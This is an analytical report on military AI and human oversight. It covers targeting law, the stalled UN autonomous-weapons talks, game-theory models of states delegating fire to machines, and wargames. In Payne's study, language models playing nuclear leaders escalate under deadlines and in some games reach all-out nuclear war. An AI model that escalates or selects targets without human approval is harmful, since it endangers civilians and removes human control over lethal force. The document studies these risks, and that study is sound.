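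Both sides' fears are most serious when time is short. During a missile attack, users have no time to replace a model that stops or correct one that picks the wrong target. The appeals court decided only whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier. It did not decide whether an autonomous weapon built on a language model could comply with Article 57, or whether Claude is good enough to try in one.

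### The United Nations talks

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended banning those that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. According to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, part of the concern is that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike. This makes it difficult to verify targets under Article 57, because the user has to do so before knowing what they are.

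States met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting, or open to, negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons.

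*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed during the last night. Løvold supports a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whatever the reader's position. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became a proposal for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". The draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m., but both were gone by 3:30.

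The states agreed that a group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it will be binding, so the agreement creates no new duty for commanders today. Switzerland, which presided, called the agreement a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

### China's wording

China has said for years that people must keep control of weapons, and in 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal ones. The paper it submitted that year defined them by five features:

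- They are lethal.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and injure regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- They learn by themselves and can exceed human expectations.

Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A battery that chooses its own targets and fires within a second would fall outside this definition if an officer had a working stop button. The proposal also covered only the use of these weapons, not their development. In 2022 China again listed the five features, this time as marks of "unacceptable" systems, and said acceptable systems are always under human control, with a person able to suspend them at any time.

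The official position is consistent with the wording only because the wording allows a great deal of automation. It would permit the kind of delegated return fire that Chinese military writers already accept. China is also bound by Article 57, which has no exception for weapons that a human can stop.

### Who decides on nuclear use

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement has no means of verification and covers only the decision itself. A leader who had five minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would still be in control in this sense, much as the captain of the Vincennes was.

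The American nuclear policy review of 2022 went further, committing the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

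### A launcher beside a clinic

Suppose a drone is following a rocket launcher that has been firing at the ferries. The launcher stops 80 metres from a building that an old map marks as a clinic. The available rules would require the following:

| Rule | With ten minutes | With ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Look for patients, check the list of protected sites, and consider a smaller weapon or a later shot | Use checks prepared earlier; hold fire if the vehicle may not be a launcher or the harm looks excessive |
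| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate human judgment, but not necessarily approval of this shot | The same; a weapon that attacks launchers by itself probably needs senior review before anyone fields it |
| January 2026 strategy | No rule for individual strikes | No rule for individual strikes |
| Anthropic's disputed terms | Claude may help with the analysis while a person decides | Claude may not choose the target and fire without a person |
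| UN outcome | No new duty | No new duty |
| China's 2018 proposal | No ban if someone can stop the weapon | No ban if someone can stop the weapon |
| Nuclear statements | Do not cover a conventional strike | Do not cover a conventional strike |

Ten minutes of drone observation can change the estimate of deaths at the clinic. Suppose there is an even chance that the clinic is open with 20 people inside, and the planned weapon would kill a quarter of them. The expected toll is 0.5 × 20 × 0.25 = 2.5 deaths. If the drone then sees ambulances and people at the door, the expected toll rises to five. If it sees a collapsed roof and an empty yard, the toll falls to almost zero. If the clinic is open, the officer could wait for the launcher to drive away from it or use a smaller warhead. The law gives no formula for weighing patients against soldiers on a ferry, so the officer still has to judge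 whether the remaining harm would be excessive.

The enemy may have parked the launcher near the clinic on purpose. That would breach its own duties, but under the protocol, one side's violation does not release the other from taking precautions. A launcher nearby also does not make the clinic itself a target.

When the officer has only ten seconds to decide, the reason for the limit matters. If the launcher is raising its tubes towards a full ferry, the officer can do little more than confirm the vehicle's identity and consult what the staff prepared. If the limit exists only because the headquarters wants a quick answer on every target, the officer should be able to ask for more time, and the headquarters should have to justify refusing.

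A battery authorized to return fire automatically can compare an enemy launcher's position with a list of protected sites almost instantly. But if doctors open an emergency clinic in a school gym at 9 p.m., a list the battery received at 6 p.m. will not include it. Someone has to find out about the clinic and send the update, or switch the battery off until they have.

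## Does fear of a faster opponent push both sides to give up oversight?

If an officer spends ten minutes checking a clinic for patients before striking a launcher outside it, the launcher's crew has ten more minutes to fire. How much the delay matters depends partly on whether the enemy's officers also check before they fire. Each side has to choose its level of oversight without knowing the other's, and both can end up with less than either wanted.

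### A game with two choices

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, share a border. Each can keep human approval for return fire or delegate the decision to machines. If only one delegates, it gains 4 from firing faster and the other loses 4. Delegation also risks accidents that harm both states, such as a false alarm that starts a battle. If the expected harm is low, it reduces each state's payoff by 1 when one side delegates and by 3 when both do. If it is high, the reductions are 5 and 7. The first number in each pair is A's payoff.

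| | Cheap accidents, B keeps approval | Cheap accidents, B delegates | Costly accidents, B keeps approval | Costly accidents, B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 | 0, 0 | −9, −1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, −5 | −3, −3 | −1, −9 | −7, −7 |

When accidents do little damage, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by delegating, whatever the other does. If B keeps human approval, A gets 3 by delegating and 0 by keeping approval too. If B delegates, A gets −3 by delegating and −5 by keeping approval. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get −3, although both would have preferred the 0 they'd get by keeping approval. Promises to keep it don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

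When accidents do enough damage, the game becomes a coordination problem. If B keeps approval, A would hurt itself by delegating, so both keep it as long as each expects the other to. But if B delegates, A loses 7 by delegating too and 9 by keeping approval. A should therefore keep approval only if it thinks the chance that B will is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, A loses an average of 3 either way.

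### Which game is it?

The answer depends on four quantities: the gain from being the only one to delegate (g), the loss from being the only one not to (l), and the harm from accidents when one side delegates (a) or both do (b). Delegating is the better choice against a restrained opponent if g > a, and against an opponent that delegates if l > b − a. Both conditions hold in the prisoner's dilemma, but only the second holds in the coordination problem. If neither holds, both sides keep human approval even without an agreement.

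Acting faster helps a lot against a mobile launcher but hardly at all against a bridge. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* explains that technology generally reduces the incentive to attack when it helps defenders more than attackers. On land, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders there.

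Accidents would do the most harm where a stray rocket could draw a nuclear-armed ally into the conflict. Restraint may therefore be easiest to sustain on the most dangerous borders, provided each side can tell what the other is doing.

In the coordination problem, seeing that B has kept human approval is enough to reassure A. In the prisoner's dilemma, it helps only if the game is repeated and A can respond. Suppose the payoffs from the case where accidents do little damage recur every month for a year, and A delegates as soon as it discovers that B has. B gains 3 a month until then and loses 3 a month afterwards, so B comes out ahead only if it keeps its delegation secret for more than six months.

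Automatic fire is easy to hide. An inspector can count missile batteries, but automatic fire is a setting that crews can change, as Patriot crews did during the 1991 Gulf War. A state could honestly show in peacetime that its weapons need human approval to fire, then drop that requirement on the first night of a war.

A crisis game gives some idea of how people react to uncertainty about a rival's AI. For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers ran the game in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They told one randomly chosen group how much AI the rival state used and did not tell the other. The groups' first responses to the crisis did not differ significantly, and over 60% of players in each combined several instruments, such as diplomacy and military moves. Players who were not told wanted the two states to understand each other's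 AI better.

With about 15 people per group, only a large difference would have shown up, and no participant had to decide whether to delegate. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, describes a much larger game in which 580 players faced a nuclear crisis with possible cyber weaknesses. Fear of those weaknesses gave players no immediate reason to strike first, but the weaknesses encouraged them to automate and to delegate in advance. This fits the game above, since delegating helps a side avoid being unable to respond in time.

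### Fear and capability

In the coordination problem, a change of belief is enough to end restraint. If A's estimate of the chance that B keeps human approval falls from 80% to 60%, A should delegate, even if B has changed nothing. B may then notice and delegate too, so an exaggerated report that B is giving up approval can lead B to give it up.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expected rivalry to push both sides to give up oversight. They argued that as systems improve and the time for reflection shrinks, people become supervisors and finally "killswitch operators", and that only a treaty would prevent fully automated systems. They treated the pressure as equal on all sides and hard to resist. Damaging accidents would weaken it, because a state that fears its own machines has a reason to limit automation.

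It is harder to judge whether the fear exceeds the capability. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) mocks the idea of war at machine speed as "just 10 years away, and it always will be". That now looks too dismissive for single tasks such as writing battle plans, but an official who reads only the figures for those tasks could easily overestimate how fast a rival's whole force can act.

Stated policy offers good evidence that rivalry speeds up the purchase of AI. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy describes military AI as a race. Drinkall lists American contracts for language models in military planning and command, awarded from 2024 to mid-2025, and finds that supporters justify such systems by "decision advantage" and the speed of modern security problems. In an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre prefers to call the rivalry an "adoption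 competition", because AI takes only about 1% of the American defence budget. But software is cheap, so a small budget share does not show that the pressure is weak.

There is much less evidence that governments are giving up human approval because they think a rival has done so. Thunderforge, one of the planning systems on Drinkall's list, has human-in-the-loop oversight. The American directive exempts systems that defend bases and ships because incoming weapons are fast, and they would be just as fast if enemy officers approved every shot. Chinese military writers also praise speed while officially keeping a human commander. Secret rules of engagement may differ from these public accounts.

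### From a false alarm to a battle

Suppose A and B have both authorised automatic return fire. Interference causes A's radar to show a false launch, like the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown, and A's battery fires at an empty field across the border. A minute later, B's battery detects this real launch and fires back, so A's battery now has a real attack to respond to. After ten minutes, each side has fired five times. Neighbouring units see the exchange and disperse their missiles, which B's ally interprets as preparation for a larger attack.

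Nobody ordered a battle, but after the first error every machine followed its instructions correctly, and commanders on each side woke up to real evidence that the other side was shooting.

Speed also creates more opportunities for the first error. If one action in 1,000 goes wrong and a force takes one action an hour, it has about a 2% chance of at least one error in a day. At one action a minute, the chance is 76%.

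The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and American share prices plunged within minutes. Exchanges then introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania sees a similar danger in military AI and proposes a safeguard like circuit breakers.

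Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safes. No authority can stop two armies the way an exchange can stop all its traders at once. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the day's most absurd trades, but no one can undo a rocket strike. And an enemy may gain by attacking during a halt, whereas most traders benefit from an orderly market.

In another respect, the comparison makes war look too fast. Launchers run out of rockets and fleets take hours to cross a strait, which gives people time to step in. Cyber operations and short-range fire have fewer of these pauses. CSIS adds that wars are rare, so a program trained on past crises would tend to treat a new crisis as unlikely to end in war. That may be true of software that advises a president, but such an estimate doesn't restrain a battery instructed to return fire after every launch.

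Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not prevent such a spiral. Johnson argued in 2020 that even decision-support tools would be destabilising, because they replace human critical thinking and intuition earlier in the process.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's 2020 exploratory study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* was built around a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia, in which China, the United States and Japan all relied heavily on AI and uncrewed systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the players' moves.

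Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise near disputed islands, while China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move baffled the Americans, and the blockade failed. Chinese forces then sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China launched a full missile attack on their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

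RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but in this sequence misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed craft would not provoke much of a response. A single game, in which people imagined how future AI would behave, cannot show how much each cause contributed.

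Japan and the United States mostly let people make decisions and put machines in danger, while China relied more on machines to make decisions and had more people in danger. RAND judged the Japanese and American approach less likely to lead to escalation, because people could intervene and losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only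 the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Payne scored each action on a scale up to 1,000. A score of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, 450 means a limited nuclear strike, and 850 means a threat against cities.

| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
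|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude's average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini's average action | 183 | 180 |
| Times a side reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 3 |

The deadline games were shorter, but this shows little because Payne capped them at half the length of the open-ended games or less. The change in GPT-5.2 is more striking. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all its deadline games, while the average actions of the other two models barely changed. It also lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint from it did not predict the change.

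GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser action it had chosen (725 in one case and 950 in the other). Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, on the fourth turn. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, as expected when even a small risk recurs every turn.

Payne acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that accompanied them. One deadline scenario included a warning that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and none of the open-ended scenarios did. The deadlines also limited the number of turns but not the time to think about each one, so they resemble a government's last chance to avoid defeat more than an officer having ten seconds to make a decision at a screen.

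Payne also reports a modest first-mover advantage, because the state cast as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. That is only one more win than an even split, and the aggressor did not actually move first, since both sides moved at once.

### What the models can tell us about commanders

Fear of a faster opponent does little to make both sides give up oversight, according to Panda and Reddie (2026) in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Their evidence comes from games between language models, so it may not apply to human commanders, who bring institutional knowledge and fears of their own. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate partly because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat.

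*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the rules of the game may matter more. Its models found ways out of a nuclear crisis until one side received the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and that side then used nuclear weapons. The games also differed from Payne's in that the models wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and League and Dawson ran too few games to tell which difference mattered.

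Few studies compare language models directly with people. Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the research found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

The simulations are more relevant to the advice commanders may receive. If a headquarters asks a model for options, any tendency to escalate near a deadline could affect the options the commander sees, and a test without deadlines would not reveal it. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne used, so a force would have to test the model it uses.

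### Does a slow response invite attack?

Requiring human approval can encourage an attacker who expects to win before the defender decides. RAND's game offers some support for this, because Japan and the United States escalated less but let China determine when the crisis got worse. A state that keeps people in charge may have to accept that risk or find another way to deter an attack.

In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and always lost to the other models, but the rules produced much of that result, so the games may not give the stronger support they seem to. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a restrained player could hardly win. The games also did not test concessions, because none of the models ever chose one.

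An attacker is tempted to strike if the defender might be unable to respond at all, so protecting the defender's forces reduces the temptation without an agreement. Suppose that, in the game with minor accidents, decoys, dispersal and spare headquarters reduce both the gain from being faster and the loss from being slower from 4 to 0.5. Delegating against an opponent that keeps human approval then yields −0.5, compared with 0 for keeping approval too. Keeping approval against an opponent that delegates yields −1.5, which is better than the −3 from also delegating. Both sides should therefore keep approval even if they do not trust each other. This does not work for incoming missiles, which hit if nobody responds in time, but launching an interceptor is less likely to look like an attack than firing a rocket across the border.

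### Hotlines, pauses and limits

A hotline lets one government tell another that a launch was a mistake. It is too slow to stop the first ten shots between automatic batteries, but it could keep the neighbouring units and the ally out of the fight. The other government has to answer, however, and in February 2023, according to the Pentagon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The other government also has to believe the caller, which would be easier if both sides had agreed beforehand to share radar records after an incident.

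Pauses can work faster because machines can carry them out. If each battery in the example had to stop after three engagements for an officer to review them, the exchange would end after six shots. A state can adopt such a limit alone, though an enemy that knows about it could provoke three shots and then attack. An agreed pause, in which both sides stop for ten minutes after any unexplained exchange, reduces that danger only if each side can see that the other has stopped. According to Rodriguez, Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but circuit breakers vital.

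Existing rules for avoiding collisions and clashes are a poor basis for limits on delegation. According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart of the Center for a New American Security, a former submarine commander, found that these rules either require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts, or cover only crewed craft. Agreements between Washington and Beijing have the same gap. New rules could start with how far an uncrewed ship must stay from a crewed one, because both sides can measure distance.

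Limits on software are harder to check, but some violations show in how a weapon behaves. Suppose A and B agree that no machine may fire across the border without human approval. Neither can inspect the other's settings, but if B's headquarters needs an hour to approve fire and B's battery answers every launch within a minute, the battery is almost certainly not waiting for approval. A would get this evidence only after the first rockets had landed, and B, if careful, could hide the setting until it needed to use it.
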